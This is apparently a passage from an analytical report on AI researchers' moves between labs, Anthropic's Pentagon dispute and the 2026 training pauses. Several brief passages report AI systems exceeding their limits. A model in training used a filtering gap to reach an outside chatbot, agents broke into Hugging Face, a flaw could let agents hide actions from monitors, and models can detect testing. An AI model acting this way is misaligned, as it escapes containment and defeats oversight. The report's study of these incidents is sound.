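Anthropic's faster hiring therefore explains a good part of DeepMind's ratio but only a small part of OpenAI's. After that adjustment, OpenAI's engineers still went to Anthropic about three and a half to five times as often as they would have if they had chosen at random. The adjustment is crude and ignores the restrictions that kept some DeepMind researchers from joining a rival, but the remaining gap is large enough that something about Anthropic probably attracted OpenAI's engineers, or something about OpenAI put them off.

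Personal ties must explain some of the movement from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's founders knew many engineers from their years at OpenAI, and each person who followed them could recommend others. No comparable group of former Anthropic employees was recruiting for OpenAI. Concern about safety led to those ties, but an engineer who joins a former colleague in 2024 may not share that concern.

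### Why people stay at Anthropic

Neither SignalFire nor Zeki recorded why anyone moved. SignalFire's own explanation for Anthropic's success included autonomy, flexible work, intellectual debate and the popularity of Claude with software developers, but did not mention safety. A few months later, Heather Doshay, a partner at SignalFire, gave more weight to Anthropic's mission and said that job candidates named Anthropic as their dream employer more often than any other company, according to Mint. Anthropic credited its commitment to safety, along with the quality of its research and its researchers.

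Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that a lab's appeal was partly "cyclic", because people want to work for whoever has the best model at the time. If he is right, Anthropic's advantage would shrink once a rival had a clearly better model, and a long pause would give a rival that lead.

Anthropic's success in hiring extends beyond the people most likely to worry about AI. According to SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), 88% of candidates for technical jobs accepted its offers, compared with 95% for jobs in sales, marketing and similar work. Technical candidates probably had more offers to choose from, which may fully explain the difference. But the high acceptance rate in sales and marketing suggests that Anthropic attracts people for reasons other than its safety research.

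Anthropic's shares give employees an obvious reason to stay. They made up nearly two-thirds of the company's spending on personnel in one quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. About 96% of employees held stock worth more than $1 million at the price set for the listing. Tiền Phong reported that Andrew Benson, whose company tracks holdings in private firms, said very few people leave Anthropic, because they understand what it would cost them. Someone who has worked there for nine months and has not yet received most of their shares has a strong financial reason to stay, whatever they think of the company's caution.

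The figures are also weak evidence about safety researchers in particular. SignalFire's retention rates cover every kind of employee, and its comparison of moves between labs covers engineers. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's employees in a year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, so a company-wide retention rate increasingly reflects people who sell or administer its products.

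Safety teams are so small that one could collapse without much effect on a company's overall retention figures. The roughly 14 safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024 made up less than 2% of its November 2023 staff, so an analyst who looked only at the company's attrition rate could easily have missed their departures.

Zeki already sorts technical staff by expertise, so it could compare attrition among safety researchers with attrition among people who train new models. If the two rates diverged after a lab delayed a model or refused a contract, that would be much stronger evidence than any ratio in Zeki's current analysis. The comparison would still rely on public profiles, which people update late or not at all.

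### DeepMind's losses

Things other than a reputation for caution can evidently keep researchers at a lab, so caution may not explain Anthropic's high retention. DeepMind is the strongest example. It kept almost as many of its early recruits as Anthropic did, and it had attracted them mainly with the freedom to do long-term science. According to Fortune (2026), DeepMind once boasted that nobody ever left.

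DeepMind's non-compete clauses may have inflated its retention figure. According to Nolan, the company kept paying researchers their normal salaries while they waited to join a rival. Researchers who had resigned but were still being paid might well have kept listing DeepMind as their employer on LinkedIn.

DeepMind has since become much less successful at keeping and attracting people. Its ratio of hires to departures has fallen, and its share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa dropped from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, according to Nolan. It still hires more people than it loses, and the fall in the ratio may be smaller than it looks. Google merged its Brain research team into DeepMind in April 2023, and if Zeki counted people from Brain as new arrivals when they updated their profiles, the starting figure of 12 was too high.

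Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that DeepMind's figures got worse as it tightened its rules on publishing. The *Financial Times* had reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was reviewing papers more strictly and holding back some sensitive work on generative AI for six months to stop competitors benefiting. Researchers found it harder to publish anything that exposed weaknesses in a product or gave away a valuable technique. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

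DeepMind's publication restrictions could matter a great deal if its researchers value publishing as much as Scott Stern's biologists did, although DeepMind did not ban publication. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that the new rules lowered the ratio. Nolan gives the ratio for 2023 and 2026 but not for the months before and after the rules changed, so it may have been falling long before April 2025.

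DeepMind was also turning from research to products in those years. Google organized the lab more tightly around its Gemini models to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In the year before July 2026, DeepMind reassigned most of the researchers who wrote its paper on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. By August, 13 of the 29 had left the company.

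Five current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale and the prospect of getting shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. They also described frustration with Google's position in the AI race. None of these is a complaint that DeepMind was too reckless. The frustration at being behind supports the argument that pausing would drive researchers away, because a lab that paused would fall behind too.

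Where people went next is no clearer a sign of whether they were concerned about safety. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Anthropic was the most common destination, but Meta and OpenAI together hired more people. Some of DeepMind's most senior researchers started companies instead. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, left in August with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, and David Silver, who had led work on game-playing systems, founded Ineffable Intelligence.

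The departures from DeepMind support one step of the talent-flight argument, that researchers leave when a lab takes away the work they came to do. They are not strictly talent flight, because DeepMind had not slowed down. The researchers had come to do open-ended science, and some left even though the lab could offer them well-funded work on Gemini. Capabilities researchers at a paused lab might be more willing to accept losing their work if they thought the reason was a good one, but these figures can't be used to estimate how many would.

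## Who joined and who left Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Hiring and retention data can't show why anyone changed jobs, but several well-known researchers publicly gave their reasons in 2026. Some of them moved soon after two Anthropic decisions, the first of which made the company look less cautious and the second more cautious. On 24 February, it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Two days later, it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The decisions came so close together that it is very hard to separate their effects on researchers.

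### The Pentagon terms Anthropic refused

Anthropic was willing to do military work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The military was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But the Pentagon now wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Amodei insisted on two exceptions.

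He argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, even where it was legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of every American's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved, mostly on practical grounds. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defense, but that today's models were not reliable enough to power them.

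The Pentagon threatened to stop using Anthropic's models, force the company to remove its safeguards, and label it a supply chain risk. According to Amodei, the government had never applied that label to an American company. On 27 February, President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. On 4 March, Anthropic received a letter confirming the designation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court and that it did not affect the vast majority of customers.

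Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, gave the court a much gloomier forecast. He said hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work might be at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. If other customers interpreted the ban broadly, the total loss could reach "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was asking the court to block the ban, so it had a reason to give a high estimate.

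Anthropic's later results suggest that it could easily afford to lose the Pentagon's business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts its revenue at $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts it at $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. Even a loss of $900 million would be less than 3% of that nine-month total. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'.

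The dispute was still unsettled in November. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in California threw out one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had acted because contract talks failed, not because Anthropic had criticized it in public. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The company also listed the dispute as a risk in its stock market prospectus, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

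So the refusal was real restraint, but Anthropic's researchers gave up very little for it. Nobody had to stop training models or drop a research project. Their shares didn't lose value in the end either, since the company was worth more than seven times as much at its listing in November as it had been the previous December. The two exceptions concerned civil liberties and unreliable weapons, so a researcher whose main fear is that AI could escape human control might have approved of the refusal without seeing it as a reason to change employers.

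### The pledge it dropped

The pledge to pause is more directly relevant to that fear. It applied whenever a model reached one of the capability thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic couldn't introduce the stricter safeguards in time, it would stop developing and deploying more powerful models.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change besides the risk of falling behind. It had struggled to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but this had mostly not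 happened.

Some of the safeguards for later models were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had judged that a security standard strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining its future safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them would have undermined the policy's purpose.

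GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause.

Anthropic arguably gave up less than the headlines suggested. A footnote in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Writers at GovAI had already thought it unlikely that the company would pause. They disliked the change at first but became more positive, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

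The new policy keeps the existing safeguards. Anthropic will adopt the more demanding ones only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead. It will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic lost trust rather than revenue when it dropped the pledge. According to GovAI, some people complained that the company had let the commitment appear more binding than it was. A researcher who had joined because of the pledge would have had good reason to reconsider in February. If many researchers had joined for that reason, we would expect some to leave over the change and say so.

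### Who joined Anthropic

The table lists eight prominent people who chose to move in 2026. It leaves out the Thinking Machines founders who returned to OpenAI in January, because safety played no known part in their decisions. A dash means news reports give no reason or no next employer.

| Name | Month | Left | Joined | Main reasons given in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Vallone | January | OpenAI | Anthropic, alignment team | – |
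| Dylan Scandinaro | February | Anthropic | OpenAI, head of preparedness | The danger from AI and the shortage of time |
| Mrinank Sharma | February | Anthropic | Hoped to study poetry | Pressure to set values aside |
| Max Schwarzer | March | OpenAI | Anthropic, technical staff | Research, trusted colleagues and Anthropic's values |
| Andrej Karpathy | May | Independent work in education | Anthropic, pretraining team | Research at the frontier |
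| Noam Shazeer | June | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | – |
| John Jumper | June | Google DeepMind | Anthropic, role undisclosed | – |
| Jacob Coxon | September | Anthropic | – | The race to build superintelligence |

Vallone spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy research team. In her last year there, she led work on how chatbots should respond to people who become emotionally dependent on them or show signs of mental distress. *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (Field, 2026) reported her move on 15 January, so neither of Anthropic's February decisions can explain it.

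At Anthropic, Vallone reports to Jan Leike, who publicly criticized OpenAI when he left in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Unhappiness with OpenAI is therefore a plausible motive for her move. But she was also moving from one safety job to another under a well-known manager, and the article includes no explanation from her.

Schwarzer is the only one of the four new arrivals known to have mentioned Anthropic's values. He had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and led post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful product. In his announcement, reproduced in exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026), he said he wanted to return to hands-on research in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. He also wrote that many of the people he most trusted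 had already joined Anthropic, and that he admired its "talent, research taste and values".

Max Schwarzer announced his move from OpenAI to Anthropic on 3 March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. CreatiAI's *VP of Research Max Schwarzer Departs for Anthropic Amidst Pentagon Contract Controversy* (2026) placed the announcement only hours after OpenAI completed its own Pentagon deal and described a "values-driven migration" between the two companies. Amodei's account suggests that OpenAI had announced the deal four days earlier, but even that is little time for an executive to arrange a new job. Schwarzer said he looked forward to supporting his friends "at this important time", which may well refer to the dispute, but he also said he had been thinking about returning to technical research for quite some time. The dispute may have strengthened a decision he was already close to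 making.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave only work-related reasons for joining Anthropic. He expected the next few years at the frontier of language models to be "especially formative" and wanted to get back to research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He was to help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, work that a long pause would stop. His move is good evidence that Anthropic can attract a famous capabilities researcher, but there is no evidence in it that the company's caution attracted him.

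Jumper may have moved to Anthropic for scientific reasons. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, the protein system whose team DeepMind later broke up, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. Anthropic was expanding in biology at the time. In April it had paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper, according to Fortune (2026).

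The Next Web suggested that Google's problem might not be pay, since neither Jumper's prestige nor the $2.7 billion Google had reportedly spent to bring Shazeer back had kept them. But pay may still have mattered, because Axios wrote in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* that shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet listed, might rise more than Google's. Axios also wrote that top researchers consider whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly. However, Shazeer and Jumper left DeepMind in the same week, and only one of them chose the lab with the more cautious reputation.

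### The Anthropic safety researcher who went to OpenAI

In February OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from an Anthropic safety team as head of preparedness, responsible for the most severe risks from OpenAI's models. The company had reassigned that responsibility several times since 2024. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said they would make changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote that AI carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was not much time to deal with them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

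OpenAI had advertised the job with base pay of up to $555,000, as Tang reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. But Anthropic also paid extremely well and its shares were rising fast, so pay alone doesn't convincingly explain Scandinaro's move. The role was also senior, and any ambitious person might have wanted it.

His statement suggests that he may also have thought he could do more good at OpenAI than at a lab where many colleagues already shared his concern. That would make him similar to the people whom users of online forums once urged to join OpenAI as watchdogs.

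Altman announced the hire on 3 February, three weeks before Anthropic dropped its pledge. So Scandinaro was not reacting to the announcement of either February decision, although he may have known a new policy was coming.

### Sharma and Coxon resign from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma had worked at Anthropic since 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team. He had studied why chatbots flatter their users and developed defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In the letter he shared with colleagues, he wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

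The letter is hard to use as evidence because Sharma named no decision or manager. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and that he hoped to take a degree in poetry. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, saw hints of tension over safety but found the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma posted it on a Monday in February, so he too left before Anthropic announced its new policy on Tuesday 24 February.

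Jacob Coxon was much more explicit when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation post he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes for civilization, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

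He complained mainly about where the race would lead. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but expected the pressure to make companies cut corners or skip steps in their oversight. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing ahead. Meanwhile, the models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they could detect when researchers were testing them.

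Coxon stayed at Anthropic only four months, so he joined after it had dropped its pledge to pause. He thought his colleagues understood the danger but left anyway, so a lab can be sincere about the risks and still lose a worried researcher just by continuing to compete.

He gave up Anthropic shares that would have started to vest two months later. He still had a financial stake in the industry through his OpenAI shares, but his sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss his reasons as an excuse.

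Two of his colleagues agreed with much of what he said and stayed. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees tended to be the most concerned. He said researchers had no reliable way to align advanced systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

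The three therefore disagreed more about what to do than about the danger. Hubinger's comment suggests that he trusted Anthropic's intentions. Coxon did not really dispute those intentions but thought the race would overwhelm them. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, many of the most worried people at Anthropic have chosen to stay and help build the technology, so a researcher's level of worry is a poor predictor of whether they will leave.

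### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate a July attack in which AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the software company Hugging Face. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether people could lose control of AI systems. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, had examined the attack.

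The three said OpenAI had used pretexts to get rid of them. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

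Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

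OpenAI replied that an investigation had found all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The three had written a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with those recommendations.

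OpenAI did not publish details of the alleged violations, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since the three may have broken rules that the company would have enforced less strictly against people it found less troublesome. In 2024, OpenAI also accused Leopold Aschenbrenner of leaking and offered no public evidence, but the similarity between the two disputes doesn't prove that either accusation was false.

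The three did not choose to leave OpenAI, and their letter suggests that they had been trying to improve it from within. They warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, the dismissals could lead other safety researchers to resign, or to stay but be less willing to object, and outsiders would see only the resignations.

### The direction of the moves

Four of the eight people in the table joined Anthropic, two joined OpenAI, and Sharma and Coxon resigned without announcing a move to a rival lab. Coxon had joined Anthropic from OpenAI earlier in the year. Counting that move, three people went from OpenAI to Anthropic and one went the other way. These numbers are far too small to measure a preference, and the press mostly covers famous researchers and dramatic resignations. But the net movement was toward Anthropic, as in the larger datasets on hiring.

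The reasons people gave fit the recruiting argument less well. Scandinaro, Sharma and Coxon all left Anthropic, and they wrote mainly about danger or values. Among those who joined, Karpathy emphasized research, and Schwarzer mentioned values along with research and friends.

This contrast probably exaggerates the difference between the two groups. People who resign in protest have to explain why, while someone who joins a lab because it seems careful can just say they are excited to start, as Vallone may have done. Even so, the best-known arrivals of 2026 are weak evidence that caution attracts researchers, since Anthropic also offered them excellent models, familiar colleagues and valuable shares.

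These cases offer no evidence that restraint drove anyone to a rival. Scandinaro, the only one of the eight who left Anthropic for another frontier lab, did so before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Coxon, who left afterwards, wanted the race to slow down. Anthropic refused a government contract without losing a well-known researcher to a competitor, but its researchers still had their normal work and their shares were rising in value at the time.

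## The training pauses of 2026 and how staff responded

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its researchers kept training models as before. Starting in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted some of their own training. The talent-flight argument is that a lab can't interrupt training for long without losing people, but these interruptions were short and each covered only part of a lab's work.

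The table lists the 2026 training pauses. OpenAI described its August halts in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its summer halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters reported OpenAI's cancelled release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| Lab | What it stopped | For how long | What continued or came next |
|---|---|---|---|
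| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | GPT-6 Astra came out in September |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Tests of its own security |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in late September | Training of frontier models resumed on 1 October |
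| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks in the summer | Lower-risk reinforcement learning |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Work on training data and algorithms |

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably disrupted the work of OpenAI's researchers the least. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Holding it back delayed a product, but researchers could keep working on the model.

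### OpenAI's 11 days

The September halt was OpenAI's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes the incident that preceded it on 20 September. While trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's internet filtering and used it to query an outside chatbot, which was not part of its task. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown staff expected did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours.

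OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and "internal inference" of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Inference means running a trained model, so the halt may have affected researchers who don't train models but use the newest ones in their work.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company wrote in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had used its strongest models for these tests, so it probably kept some of them running during the pause. On 23 October, it announced that training had resumed three weeks earlier.

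Safety-minded staff might not have seen this pause as a sign of caution, because OpenAI stopped only after its containment had failed. On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

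### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its own delay. In September, Amodei had written that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. According to his explanation, reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before training another generation of models. It would use the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

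Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, six weeks without any progress would mean losing about as much improvement as 12 weeks would have in late 2025. Amodei also promised to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

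Some progress continued, though. Mathur reports that Anthropic was improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments, and checking major new algorithms for safety before using them in training. A capabilities researcher could therefore spend December preparing for the run due to start in January.

One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend its computing power on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that a fake pause would sacrifice the company's credibility for a very small gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. The commenter was guessing, but Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both labs had unreleased models far more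 powerful than anything they had put on sale. If the delay fell in a natural gap between pretraining runs, Anthropic's researchers gave up very little, and their willingness to accept it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a bigger loss.

Anthropic may also have held back products. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News mentions only the delay in training, so the extent of any halt in releases is unclear.

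### Staff moved to safety work

The forum post on employee incentives had suggested giving everyone at a lab a second role to take up during a pause. Anthropic did something similar when it moved dozens of technical employees, and then more than 100 others, to safety and security work. According to Mathur, the first group came mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and the second included some senior leaders of technical teams.

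Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September, about 56% of them technical, or nearly 3,000 people. If "dozens" means 25 to 100 people and everyone in the second group is also technical, the transfers involve roughly 4% to 7% of technical staff. The share of the pretraining team could be much higher.

Moving senior people addresses one of the forum post's main worries, that high-status capabilities researchers with nothing to do would persuade colleagues to leave with them. Someone who leads a security project during the delay has work to do and a reason to keep a team together. But Anthropic could have chosen these people because they cared most about safety or because it needed their skills, and people chosen for one reason might react very differently from those chosen for the other if the assignment dragged on.

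The transfers might slow Anthropic down more than the delay itself. Pretraining can start in January with much the same plan, but if more than 100 people stay on safety projects, the teams that build new models will have to replace them or work without them. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic's decision was more than a delay for this reason.

### The rise in Anthropic's shares

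Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay and closed at $106.45. The company had gone public 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to ABC News. The rise appears to contradict the prediction that a pause will lower the value of employees' shares and so give them a reason to leave.

But most of the rise probably had nothing to do with the delay. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) reported that a rebound in AI stocks had already lifted the shares 10.5% by early afternoon in New York, nearly three hours before Eadicicco's story appeared. The technology-heavy Nasdaq also rose 1.45% that day, and Anthropic had gained about 11% the previous Friday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

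Anthropic's share price had swung sharply since the listing. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives an offer price of $83, a first-day high of $115.10 and a low of $73.85 on 25 November. By 3 December the shares had reached a record $122.18, 65% above that low. Swings that large would make it very hard to detect the effect of postponing one training run.

An even simpler objection to the idea that investors rewarded the delay on 30 November is that they didn't reward it six days earlier, when it first became public. An Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned a delay in pretraining to Mills, whose story came out before the market opened on 24 November. The shares fell below their offer price for the first time that day.

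The average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price and would have been worth about $59 million at the record price on 3 December. The delay therefore doesn't yet show whether staff would stay if their shares were losing value.

### What a few weeks of departures could show

The best-known departures of those weeks were not talent flight. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, soon after its summer slowdown, because he thought the company was still racing. Three safety researchers at OpenAI lost their jobs, rather than choosing to leave, around the time its training resumed.

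Even complete turnover figures for these weeks would be weak evidence of whether the delay made researchers leave. Suppose 200 researchers at Anthropic work on pretraining and 7% of them leave in a normal year, the rate implied by Zeki's figures. That is 14 departures a year, or about 1.6 in six weeks. If the delay doubled the rate, about three people would leave in six weeks. But even if the delay had no effect, there would be about a 22% chance of three or more departures, assuming that people leave independently of each other.

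Six months of data would be much more informative. The same team would normally lose seven people in that time, and a doubled rate would mean 14. If the underlying rate had not changed, 14 or more people would leave only about 1% of the time. OpenAI's pause was even shorter, at 11 days. At the higher rate estimated for its technical staff, about 21% a year, a team of 200 would normally lose between one and two people in that time, even if no one objected to the pause.

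People also need time to act on a grievance. A researcher who was angry on the first day of OpenAI's September pause would have had to find another job, agree terms and resign within 11 days to count as a departure during it. Most people would wait, and by the time they had an offer, the work they wanted to do would have resumed. Anthropic's staff knew in advance that their delay was due to end in January, so they had even more reason to wait.

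Later figures for Anthropic will be hard to interpret for a different reason. Some people may have planned to stay until the listing and leave once they could sell their shares, regardless of what the company did about pretraining. If they leave in early 2027, their departures could look like a reaction to the delay. Comparing the pretraining team with teams whose work continued would help, since both went through the listing.

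### What the employees' letter asked for

Statements by staff are better evidence of what they want, but not of what they would give up to get it. The largest is "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories asked for government support for an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not ask their own employers to stop first.

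The signatories were a minority of the workforce. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had roughly 14,000 employees between them, based on September's figure for Anthropic and estimates from mid-2025 for the other two. Even if all 1,200 signatories worked at these three labs, they would be only about 8% of the total, and less if OpenAI or DeepMind has grown since. Those who didn't sign may still have agreed. Some may not have seen the letter, and others may have wanted something stronger.

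Signing was probably easier at some labs than at others. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed. An employee there risked little by joining them and may even have pleased a manager. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly suggests that candidates may name a safety practice as their reason for joining Anthropic because they think it will help them get the job. If they then repeat that reason to the companies they turned down, as Amodei asks, those companies could overestimate how much safety matters in recruitment.

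Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune that the labs' temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent harm and should use the extra time to introduce them.

In his second essay, Amodei also proposed laws that would limit how far AI companies can hand AI development over to AI itself, and would control the pace of development more generally. Under such laws, a researcher who wanted to escape a slowdown would have to move abroad rather than to another American lab. International agreement might come later. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had described a plan in which countries coordinate before the United States introduces serious regulation, but it now suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

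People who support common rules can still disagree a good deal about how much to slow down. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei has not said whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The letter's signatories would also disagree on this question. Some who signed its request for the tools to control the pace may want each new model to arrive a few months later, with better safeguards, while others may want nobody to build superintelligence for decades.

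### Staff alarm in late November

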